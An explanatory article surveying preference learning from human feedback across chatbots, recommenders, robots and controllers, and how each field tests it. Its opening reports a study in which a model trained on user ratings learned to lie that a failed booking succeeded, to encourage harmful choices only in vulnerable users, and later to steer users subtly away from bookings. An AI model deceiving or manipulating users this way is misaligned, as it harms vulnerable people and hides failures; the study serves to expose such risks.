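Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who had worked on that problem in recommenders, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on user ratings. It came out five months before the GPT-4o update and described a worse version of the same failure. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

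In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it supported them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

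Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers ran the experiment again with only 2 per cent of users who would. The model learned to encourage those users and went on giving everyone else sensible advice. If these users reward only encouragement and the others reward only good advice, a model that always gives good advice pleases 98 per cent of users, so it can still gain by telling the two groups apart and pleasing everybody. The descriptions of the vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible, but the result did not depend on those hints.

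Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in safety data, including comparisons that Anthropic's raters had made for harmlessness. The behaviour hardly declined, even when such data made up as much as three quarters of the training set. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to a subtler trick. It began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The models' results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often unremarkable, and models also trained on safety data looked safer than before but behaved about as badly in therapy conversations.

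The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how often this happens in products. Paid raters offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. That protection is lost when the people who talk to the model also rate its answers, as they do in ChatGPT.

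### Safety work inside the standard process

Developers still work on safety, and much of that work now takes place inside the same training process that makes models useful. Lambert and Timbers note that Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. That model scores the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final summary. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

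Refusals have improved since Anthropic's early assistant recommended therapy to anyone who sounded displeased. *Constitutional AI* trained its successor to explain its refusals, and developers now test for refusing too much as well as too little. Anthropic reports that its June 2026 models very rarely refuse harmless requests, but that they had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions its chatbot receives, and planned to fix it in training for later models.

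For the most serious risks, developers no longer rely on training alone. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5, the version for the general public, separate programs check for dangerous requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and can pass the conversation to a less capable model. DeepSeek likewise recommends running R1 with a separate risk control system. Control engineers had similarly put a safety filter between a learned controller and the robot, although their filter came with a mathematical guarantee, at least in theory.

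Written specifications are the largest addition. Raters' instructions used to be internal documents, and the raters' combined choices determined the goal of training. OpenAI now publishes its Model Spec and uses it as one of the criteria for reward, and Anthropic says its later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in its constitution. Outsiders can therefore read and criticise what a company wants. But they still can't see the comparisons or the weights on the reward signals, so hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether the training follows the document, as Lambert points out.

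## What did language-model methods change in recommenders, robots and controllers?

Researchers in recommender systems, robotics and control had learned from comparisons for years before chatbots made the method famous. From about 2024, many of them adopted the versions that language-model developers used, often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Recommender companies changed their training methods but kept almost the same goals. In robotics, AI models replaced people in much of the work of judging comparisons. Some control engineers began to learn a controller's whole cost function from comparisons, while exoskeleton researchers mostly kept their older methods.

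### DPO and the recommender researchers' own loss

Some recommenders are now language models. Developers give the model a list of titles a user has recently watched or read, along with some candidates, and it predicts which candidate the user will choose next. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually trained these models only on the right answers, so the models never learned to rank the right title above the wrong ones. They used DPO instead, treating the title the user chose next as the preferred answer and randomly picked candidates as the rejected ones.

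Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which recommender researchers introduced in 2009, had made the same assumption, that people reject whatever they don't choose. Chen and colleagues show that its loss is also closely related to DPO's. DPO scores an answer by dividing its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model. If the starting model has learned nothing about recommendation and gives every title about the same probability, the division changes nothing and DPO becomes a form of BPR.

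Chen and colleagues' main addition was to compare the chosen title with several rejected ones at once. They used the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had applied to raters' choices among four continuations, but with DPO's scores, which come from the policy itself. With this formula, training pushes down hardest on the rejected titles with the highest scores. If three rejected titles score 2, 0 and 0, the first receives 79 per cent of the downward push.

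The resulting model picked the right title 66, 66 and 53 per cent of the time on datasets of books, music and films respectively. The best earlier language-model recommender scored 53, 45 and 47 per cent. Ordinary DPO with one rejected title scored 64, 63 and 49 per cent, so the extra rejected titles explain only part of the gain. In this work, aligning a model with a user means predicting the user's next choice.

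### Alignment at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video apps have about 400 million daily users, put these methods into a commercial product. Recommenders usually pass videos through a chain of programs that each narrow down the candidates. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the chain with one model that generates a list of videos much as a language model generates a sentence. Each video has a three-part code, and the model generates the codes one part at a time.

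A chatbot developer can show a rater two answers to the same question. A recommender usually has only one chance to respond to each request, so no user compares two lists. Deng and colleagues used a reward model in the user's place:

1. They train the reward model on records of past behaviour to predict how long someone will watch a list of videos, and how likely that person is to view, like or follow.
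2. For 1 per cent of the training data, the current recommender writes 128 different lists for the same user.
3. The reward model picks the best and worst lists, and DPO trains the recommender to favour the best one.
4. The updated recommender writes new lists, and the process repeats.

Repeating the process keeps the comparisons close to what the current model produces, unlike ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. But the "preference" in each pair is a prediction about behaviour, not a comparison made by a person.

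The reward model also scored the offline tests, so the recommender was almost bound to do well on them. For example, the highest predicted chance of a like rose from 6.6 to 12.0 per cent. A live test on 1 per cent of the main page's traffic is better evidence. Total watch time there was 1.21 per cent higher than with the old system before the preference training, and 1.68 per cent higher after it. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the live system had limitations on interactions such as likes, which the reward model had predicted would improve.

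Kuaishou soon switched from DPO to the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for mathematics, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Kuaishou's engineers point out that a good recommendation is much harder to define than a correct answer in mathematics, and that the company has hundreds of competing goals from users, video creators and the platform. Their reward comes from a neural network that combines clicks, likes, viewing and other behaviour into one score for each user. They dropped the KL penalty because training the model to imitate real viewing sessions at the same time kept it stable.

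In a section on "industrial scenario alignment", the report describes adding rewards for the company's other needs, including commercial ones. Alignment here means fitting the system to whatever the company wants, and users' preferences are only part of that.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) went further and used viewing time itself as the main reward. It argued that this avoids reward hacking, which learned reward models are susceptible to. People spend longer on longer videos, so the program compares each viewing with that person's earlier viewings of similarly long videos. If someone watches a half-minute video for at least as long as 18 of 20 similar ones, it scores 0.9. The top quarter of videos in each batch count as +1, those the user marks "dislike" count as −1, and the program ignores the rest.

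The choice of reward affected comments much more than time in the app. In live tests on the main app, training against the reward model raised comments by 15.5 per cent and time in the app by 0.27 per cent. Training on viewing time raised comments by 0.9 per cent and time in the app by 0.30 per cent. The engineers treat time in the app as the most important measure. In the larger trial that followed, they used viewing time alone as the reward to keep the system simple.

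The claim about reward hacking is right in the narrow sense that measured viewing time doesn't contain a reward model's prediction errors. It is wrong if the goal is to satisfy users, because a system can keep people watching things they would rather not have seen, as the Twitter study found for engagement. The reward also didn't protect new videos. When the new model answered every request from a separate group of users, likes, comments and similar interactions rose by 10 to 29 per cent, but views of videos with little history fell by 45 per cent on the main app and 37 per cent on its lighter version, which the engineers called "a critical challenge".

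Other companies' results have a similar gap between the stated aim and the measure. *MTRec* (2025) observes that someone who clicks on a video may not be satisfied after watching it, but its evidence of better recommendations on a large video platform is that people watched for about 7 per cent longer. *GenRec* (2026) describes an "RL-aligned" shopping recommender that the Chinese retailer JD now uses in full production. The aligned version raised clicks by 9.5 per cent and transactions by 8.7 per cent, compared with 8.5 and 7.3 per cent for the version without alignment. The training corrected a "misalignment" between clicks and purchases. A purchase is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a click, since it costs money, but it is still implicit feedback.

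### Robots with AI judges

Robotics researchers had long struggled with the effort of collecting preferences from people. Vision-language models, which are language models that can also interpret images, offered a way to get preferences with little human effort. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a person only has to describe the task in words. The program shows the model two images and prompts it to analyze how well each one achieves the goal. It then feeds that analysis back to the model and prompts it to choose the better image. The program discards pairs for which the model's output favors neither image and fits a reward model to the rest in the usual way.

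The AI judge has much the same job as the contractors of 2017, who also followed a written goal and could answer "can't tell". But the contractors watched short clips, while this judge sees single images, so it can't tell whether a robot pushed a drawer closed gently or slammed it.

*VLP* (2025) uses videos instead, training its judge on pairs of them with written instructions from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The researchers deliberately included attempts of different quality so that it was clear which of two was better. The judge therefore learned how well attempts perform a task, which may leave out things that a person in the room would care about. *Preference VLM* (2025) still uses a small number of human answers to improve the AI judge's labels. It did as well as existing methods or better with half as much human feedback.

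Researchers also kept trying to ask people fewer and better questions. Participants in Palan and colleagues' study had complained about waiting time, and Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) returned to that problem in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. They choose a batch of questions with a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool for picking dissimilar items, and adapt it to favour informative questions as well. They note that the usual logistic model of people's choices has also worked when vision-language models supplied the answers, so batch selection and model-supplied answers could be combined to save human effort.

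### Preference tuning for general-purpose robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some of these models divide movements into a small set of units and generate them one after another, as a language model generates words. Methods such as DPO need little adaptation for these models, because the policy assigns a probability to a movement just as a language model does to a sentence.

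*GRAPE* (2024) applies this kind of training to whole trajectories, including both successful and failed attempts. It generates the preferences automatically, based on an objective that designers can change. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes GRAPE for needing pairs of attempts under the same conditions, which it calls infeasible in the real world. Developers can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, but to repeat a robot's task in a kitchen, someone would have to put every cup back exactly where it was. The 2025 method instead learns from a person's interventions while the robot is working.

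"Alignment" has several meanings in this work. *VISTA* (2026) uses it for agreement between a robot's actions and what its camera shows. The idea comes from work on vision-language models, which sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture because they make too little use of the image. A robot with the same fault may reach for a cup where one is likely to be instead of where the camera shows it.

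*SmoothVLA* (2026) comes closer to physical safety, because it optimises the smoothness of robots' movements to align them with "physical constraints". Smooth movement is probably gentler on the robot and its surroundings. But optimising for smoothness only makes jerky movements less likely, whereas a control barrier function is meant to block unsafe commands. Even if every judge prefers runs without collisions, any preference tuning will only teach the robot to collide less often, without guaranteeing that it never will. Success rates don't measure physical safety, since a robot can complete its task and still knock something over. Researchers would have to count collisions or measure forces, preferably on real machines.

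Some of these researchers now describe preference learning as having come from language models. *SmoothVLA* cites Christiano, Ziegler and Rafailov when it introduces the subject. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) presents preference learning as a key component of RLHF and then lists applications in robotics. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had themselves acknowledged drawing on Akrour's work on robots.

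### Learning a controller's cost

*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct borrowing in control engineering. It gives language-model training as a common application of preference learning, and cites Ziegler and Stiennon. Its co-author Alberto Bemporad had earlier helped to develop GLISp, which used comparisons to tune a controller's settings. The new method instead learns the cost that the controller minimises. It uses the Bradley-Terry model with costs in place of scores, so the option with the lower cost is more likely to be preferred, though Krupa and colleagues present the formula simply as logistic regression.

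The researchers gave each trajectory its own cost, instead of training a program to compare two trajectories and predict which one the user would prefer. This let a model predictive controller (MPC) minimise the cost within the machine's stated limits. If the model of the user is right, the user won't prefer any other permitted trajectory to the one the controller plans.

GLISp needed a new run of the machine for every comparison. Krupa and colleagues collect the runs first and then compare them in different pairs, so 50 runs allow up to 1,225 comparisons.

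Krupa and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of three objects joined by springs. The controller pushes or pulls the two outer objects with a force of at most 1 to bring all three to rest. The "human" in the title is a formula that always prefers the trajectory with the lower weighted sum of squared positions, speeds and forces. They gave the learned cost the same general form, so a perfect fit was possible.

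| Training pairs | Correct predictions on 500 test pairs | Average true cost of the controller's runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

In the last column, 1 is the average for a controller given the true formula. The accuracy figures are slightly inflated because the researchers fitted 20 cost functions for each size of training set and kept the one that did best on the test pairs. Random weights already predicted 82.6 per cent of the answers, so 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Better predictions didn't always lead to better control. The cost function learned from 100 pairs predicted slightly more answers than the one learned from 60, but its controller performed worse.

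A second experiment shows this more clearly. The simulated user now preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, and used the smaller peak force to break ties. A quadratic cost can only approximate that preference. After 20 comparisons, the learned cost correctly predicted 90.6 per cent of the test answers, yet its controller typically took 16 steps to settle, while controllers with random weights took 10. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical time fell to 8 steps.

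Krupa and colleagues removed the force limits in this experiment to let the controller settle faster. With 1,000 comparisons, the average peak force was 2.38, well over the earlier limit of 1. When they also removed the preference for smaller forces, it rose to 6.38, which might break a real motor. Engineers keep limits separate from the learned cost because a user who cares mostly about speed will teach the controller to use as much force as it can.

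When the limits are in place, the controller plans within them whatever cost function it has learned, provided that a permitted plan exists. A stable controller brings the machine back towards its target and keeps it there, which engineers usually prove from properties of the cost function. Krupa and colleagues allow almost any cost function, including a neural network, and acknowledge that their general method does not guarantee stability, so a machine could stay within every limit and still swing back and forth indefinitely.

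### Fewer questions, but still no people

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, tried to reduce the number of comparisons. They also compared only runs with the same starting position. The 2025 study had paired runs from different positions, but a run that starts at the target will usually win even if the controller does nothing useful. This may be why random weights had predicted so many answers in that study.

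One of their two methods chooses from an existing pool of pairs, using

(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × (distance from earlier questions + distance between the two trajectories)

P is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first trajectory. The first factor is 0.45 when P is 0.55 and 0.05 when P is 0.95, so the program favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. The last term keeps it from choosing two nearly identical trajectories, which was the weakness of Sadigh's early formula for self-driving cars. The other method creates new questions by running the latest controller from an unfamiliar starting position and comparing it with an older controller.

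Both methods began with 20 comparisons and added 20 more. Over 200 new starting positions, the simulated user chose between each method's controller and one trained on 300 comparisons, preferring the first method's in 101 cases and the second's in 98. Forty well-chosen comparisons therefore worked about as well as 300. But after each question, the researchers fitted two cost functions and kept the one whose controller settled faster in a simulation. They point out that in practice a person would have to make that choice too, so the methods would need more than 40 answers.

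A related project applied preference-learned costs outside engineering, to a program that assigns Covid-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025) try to learn which assignments people consider fair, and mention RLHF and DPO as promising precedents. They fit the cost with a penalty like the one in Joachims's Ranking SVM and keep the original constraints, so every patient gets a place and no facility exceeds its capacity.

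The simulated user combines the original financial cost with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisation software, applied to features such as the number of patients at the first facility. The function is meant to imitate complicated preferences, but it has no particular connection with fairness. The demonstration can therefore show whether the program learns a difficult preference, but not whether patients or doctors would find its decisions fair.

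### Exoskeletons keep the older methods

Exoskeleton researchers test their methods on people wearing real machines and have borrowed much less from language models. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3.8-kilogram device that helps the wearer's hips move. In each round, the wearer tries two settings and says which is better. The answers are used to fit a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of untried settings from similar ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Bayesian optimisation uses both to choose the next two settings. Tucker and colleagues, whose exoskeleton work grew out of dueling bandits, had earlier used the same kind of preference model.

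Liu and colleagues considered training a preference model on many people's comparisons beforehand, which is closer to what chatbot developers do. They rejected this because the data would be expensive to collect, especially from rehabilitation patients, and because the model may not suit a new wearer. Their method adjusted six numbers in 20 rounds and found wearers' preferred settings with 90.7 per cent accuracy in validation.

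In treadmill and outdoor tests, the tuned device lowered wearers' metabolic rate by about 15 per cent and their heart rate by 6 to 8 per cent compared with walking unassisted. This shows that the device reduces effort, but not how much of the reduction comes from matching each person's preferences. The results also do not measure the risk of a fall.

A wearer's preferences may also change with walking speed or the weight of a load, and learning them afresh for each condition would be tiring for the wearer. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to apply answers given in one condition to similar conditions. Its model uses a bell curve, as Thurstone's did, and allows for ties. If one setting is worth 0.35 more than another on the paper's scale, the predicted probability is 84 per cent that the wearer will prefer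 it, 15 per cent that they will call a tie and less than 1 per cent that they will prefer the other.

Baek and colleagues analysed data from nine healthy adults who had used ankle and elbow devices. They compared preferences estimated from only five trials per condition with those estimated from all the data. Sharing information between conditions raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow. Matching this without sharing would have taken about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow. In simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly from one condition to the next. They did this analysis after collecting the data, and have yet to show that the method helps while someone is wearing the device.

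## How did each community decide that the method worked?

Each community mostly tested the method the way it already tested everything else. Lambert and colleagues point out that control problems have a clear notion of success, such as using the least energy, so most cost functions identify a best possible behaviour. Models of human preferences don't identify one. Developers of language models kept the optimisation methods but had no clear measure of success, so they often used people's preferences as both the goal and the test.

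| Community | Usual evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and recommendation | Bounds on regret; live tests | Results that users choose, click or watch less | Harm that doesn't lower the measured behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning | Recovery of a known reward from a simulated teacher's answers | A program that can't learn a goal even from good answers | Judges who are fooled, or who want something else |
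| Robotics | User studies; hardware trials | Behaviour that works only in simulation or that participants dislike | Rare accidents; effects on people unlike the participants |
| Control engineering | Constraint violations; stability | Broken limits and motion that never settles | Limits nobody wrote down; errors in the model of the machine |
| Language models | Win rates; reward-model accuracy | Answers that judges like less | Errors that the judges share |

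### Regret, live tests and stated limits

Yue and Joachims's bound on regret, the loss from showing people worse options while a system learns, holds only if people choose in the way the theorem assumes. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a program that learns robot tasks from comparisons. Under this bound, the program's average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes Gaussian-process models with correct uncertainty estimates, but the program they tested uses ensembles of models, so the proof covers an idealised version of it.

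A company can test a recommender on live users without a theory of how people choose. If it assigns users to the old or new system at random, a large enough difference in viewing time probably comes from the system. This can reveal that a recommender bores people even though it did well on past data. To find out whether it keeps them watching things they regret, the company also has to ask them.

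Control engineers count how often a machine exceeds its limits and check that it settles. They also try to prove that it will stay within those limits and settle, because rare failures are hard to find by testing. A robot that collides in 9.5 per cent of its runs still has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 runs without a collision.

Safety also needs to be measured separately from performance. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), programs trained on comparisons performed considerably better than one trained on another kind of label, for the same amount of human time. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on the "grass rate", the paper's measure of safety. Only the method that also used people's justifications stood out on that measure.

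### Simulated teachers and B-Pref

Many researchers adopted Christiano and colleagues' test, which uses a hidden reward and a simulated teacher, because it is fast and gives a definite result. But the usual simulated teacher never makes a mistake.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, set out to make the test more realistic. B-Pref is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and measures on which researchers can compare methods. Its perfect teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Five other teachers each differ from it in one way:

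- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it often picks the worse clip when the totals are close.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher counts each step 10 per cent less than the one after it. A reward ten steps before the end counts only 35 per cent as much as one at the end.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer if neither clip is good enough.
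- The undecided teacher calls two clips equal if their totals are similar.

The main measure is the trained policy's average reward divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means that the policy trained on comparisons earned as much as the one trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues ran two methods ten times on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One was an updated version of the 2017 method, and the other, PEBBLE, lets the robot explore by itself before anyone answers a question. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers. On hard tasks such as four-legged walking, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one, perhaps because a forced choice between two similar clips exaggerates the difference.

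Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of these teachers may exactly match a person. They all still start from the correct reward, so none can be fooled. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also objects to adding up the rewards in a clip, because labels produced this way don't match human judgements. Its simulated teacher instead judges behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible.

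### Comparing the program with people

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested the perfect simulated teacher against real people. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run, and the majority's answer became the label.

Policies trained on labels from people and from a program did about equally well over ten rounds of questions. When training continued after the last round without new answers, the policy trained on the program's labels did better. For standing, it averaged 96 per cent of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 61 per cent for the policy trained on people's labels. The percentages were 91 and 80 for walking, and 60 and 53 for running. People had given better guidance than the program in the first round,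 when the movements were almost random, but they struggled to choose between two nearly correct movements. The figure they taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated teachers are good enough for developing methods and testing their parts. On these three tasks, though, the finished behaviour was better with simulated teachers than it would be if people supplied the answers.

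*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of the studies that used human participants, only 41 per cent included non-experts.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 also rely on programs to simulate human feedback. *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) used only simulated answers, following B-Pref but making the answers unreliable when two clips are similar. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) concludes that it demonstrates the effectiveness of "multi-type human feedback", although a program generated the feedback. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model produced the test labels, so the experiment can't show what happens when people's choices don't follow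 that model. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's simulated errors to a system in which people approve or disapprove of single clips.

Other researchers add a small test with human answers. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a program's answers for its 16 main tasks, then tried three datasets of stored human judgements, where its method came first on two and second on the third. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing a program with people lowered the average result over seven datasets only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the result on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

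*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study with eight people who rated clips instead of comparing them. Some used four rating levels and others as many as twelve, and they often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. Policies trained on their ratings still performed nearly as well as those trained on simulated ratings.

Studies with so few participants can't settle much. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried a new way of comparing clips, and it produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two tools were equally good, the new one would still do at least this well 17 per cent of the time, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. A study's design can matter as much as its size. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered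 400 questions with each clip's total reward displayed above it "as a soft reference", so their answers were hardly an independent check on a program that bases its answers on the reward.

### People beside robots

User studies in robotics can measure things that rewards don't record, such as whether someone feels safe. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people working with robots. It included only studies that had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Even among these, ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies' participants did not represent the robots' intended users. Only one study measured trust and one perceived safety, while four looked at robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions.

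Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment in virtual reality, where a robot moved near the participants. They measured physical safety by the inverse of the time to collision. A robot approaching at one metre per second would arrive in two seconds from two metres away, which gives 0.5, and in half a second from half a metre away, which gives 2. They used a questionnaire to measure how safe participants felt. Feedback that participants gave whenever they wanted matched those feelings better than feedback the system asked for, so the timing of the questions can affect what a study finds.

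Many user studies don't involve a physical robot either. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people chose between robot paths drawn as arrows on a picture. This kind of study can show whether a program learns which path people prefer, but not whether they would be willing to share a room with the robot.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, which researchers from several universities launched in 2023, became the best-known contest between language models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes it as an open platform for evaluating models through people's pairwise preferences. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two models labelled only A and B, and can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

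The site fits the votes with the Bradley-Terry model. Each model gets a single score R, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the votes that aren't ties. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. It also points out that the published votes don't identify the voters, so one person may have cast many of them. That makes the scores less certain than the number of votes suggests.

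The votes come from real users asking their own questions, which is a considerable advantage over a fixed test that developers can prepare for. But voters also reward presentation. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers models that accept images, found that the highest-rated open model ranked where it did largely because of the style of its answers, not its ability. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters have also become more demanding over time, based on the site's repeated votes on model versions that did not change.

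### The dispute over the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, led the study. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the result they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Scoring the released version on new votes would remove this inflation, but not the advantage of having learned which of the 27 versions voters like best.

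The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30 per cent. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

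LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard, not the study's figure of 8.8 per cent, which left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more, saying that the numbers in the relevant plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena said it tried to meet every company's requests for tests, and disputed that submitting more versions automatically gives an advantage.

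In its first statement, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this missed the main point, since companies could still test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw those they didn't release. The corrections weaken the estimates of how unfair the leaderboard was, but they don't address his objection.

### Testing the reward model and replacing the voter

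RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, tests reward models in isolation. Each model scores a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and the benchmark counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some pairs differ in a small but verifiable way, such as a bug in a program or a false statement.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with new prompts written by people. On most questions, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25 per cent. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version.

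Many developers also use a language model to judge finished systems. MT-Bench, for example, uses a model such as GPT-4 to assess a chatbot's answers to a series of open-ended questions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents this as a cheap approximation of human preferences. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also says that it makes scoring affordable, but that people must still create the tests and supply the correct answers.

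Evidence that a model can stand in for people is sometimes thin. *RLHS* (2025) had a language model play a customer choosing between two shops, and the model's choice matched the majority choice among 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But a model that agrees with the majority 74 per cent of the time would match all ten about once in twenty attempts.

### Does an accurate reward model train a good policy?

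A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 closely tracked the quality of the answers it chose when it only had to pick the best of several. The score was a poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it had been built from a different base model than the policy.

Results from control tasks are similar. Metcalf and colleagues found that human and simulated labels could disagree a good deal and still produce similar policies. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences. The method beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry approach in most control experiments, although the accuracies differed only slightly. Krupa and colleagues had already found that one cost function predicted more answers correctly than another but controlled the machine worse.

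A reward model's accuracy on test pairs can be a poor guide to how a policy trained against it will behave, partly because accuracy counts every pair equally, while training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly, and all five errors come from overrating answers with invented references. A policy trained against it may still learn to put invented references in every answer. Over-optimisation experiments measure this kind of failure, which a fixed set of pairs can easily miss.

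Accuracy also measures only whether the scores are in the right order, not how large they are. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to simulated comparisons and found that its rewards bunched together in the middle of the range. Policies that relied on this model earned much less reward than policies given the true reward.

### An answer that looks right

If 60 per cent of people prefer a polished wrong answer to the correct one, then in an arena a chatbot that always gives the wrong answer would lead one that gives the correct answer by about 70 rating points. A hundred votes would put its win rate at 60 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points. Ten thousand votes would narrow the margin of error to one percentage point, which would only make people more confident in a ranking that puts the wrong answer first.

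The other preference-based tests give the same result as the arena. Under regret, the wrong answer counts as the best option, and each showing of the correct one adds 0.1. A reward model that always favours the wrong answer matches 60 per cent of the votes, while one that always favours the correct answer matches 40 per cent. A model judge chosen for agreeing with the majority would also pick the wrong answer. A policy trained on the votes would give that answer every time if there were no penalty for drifting from its starting model.

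The B-Pref benchmark would not detect the problem of errors that most people share. Its simulated "mistaken" teacher gets 10 per cent of answers wrong, and each error is independent, so the majority of three answers is right 97 per cent of the time. But when 60 per cent of people are fooled by the same thing, the majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

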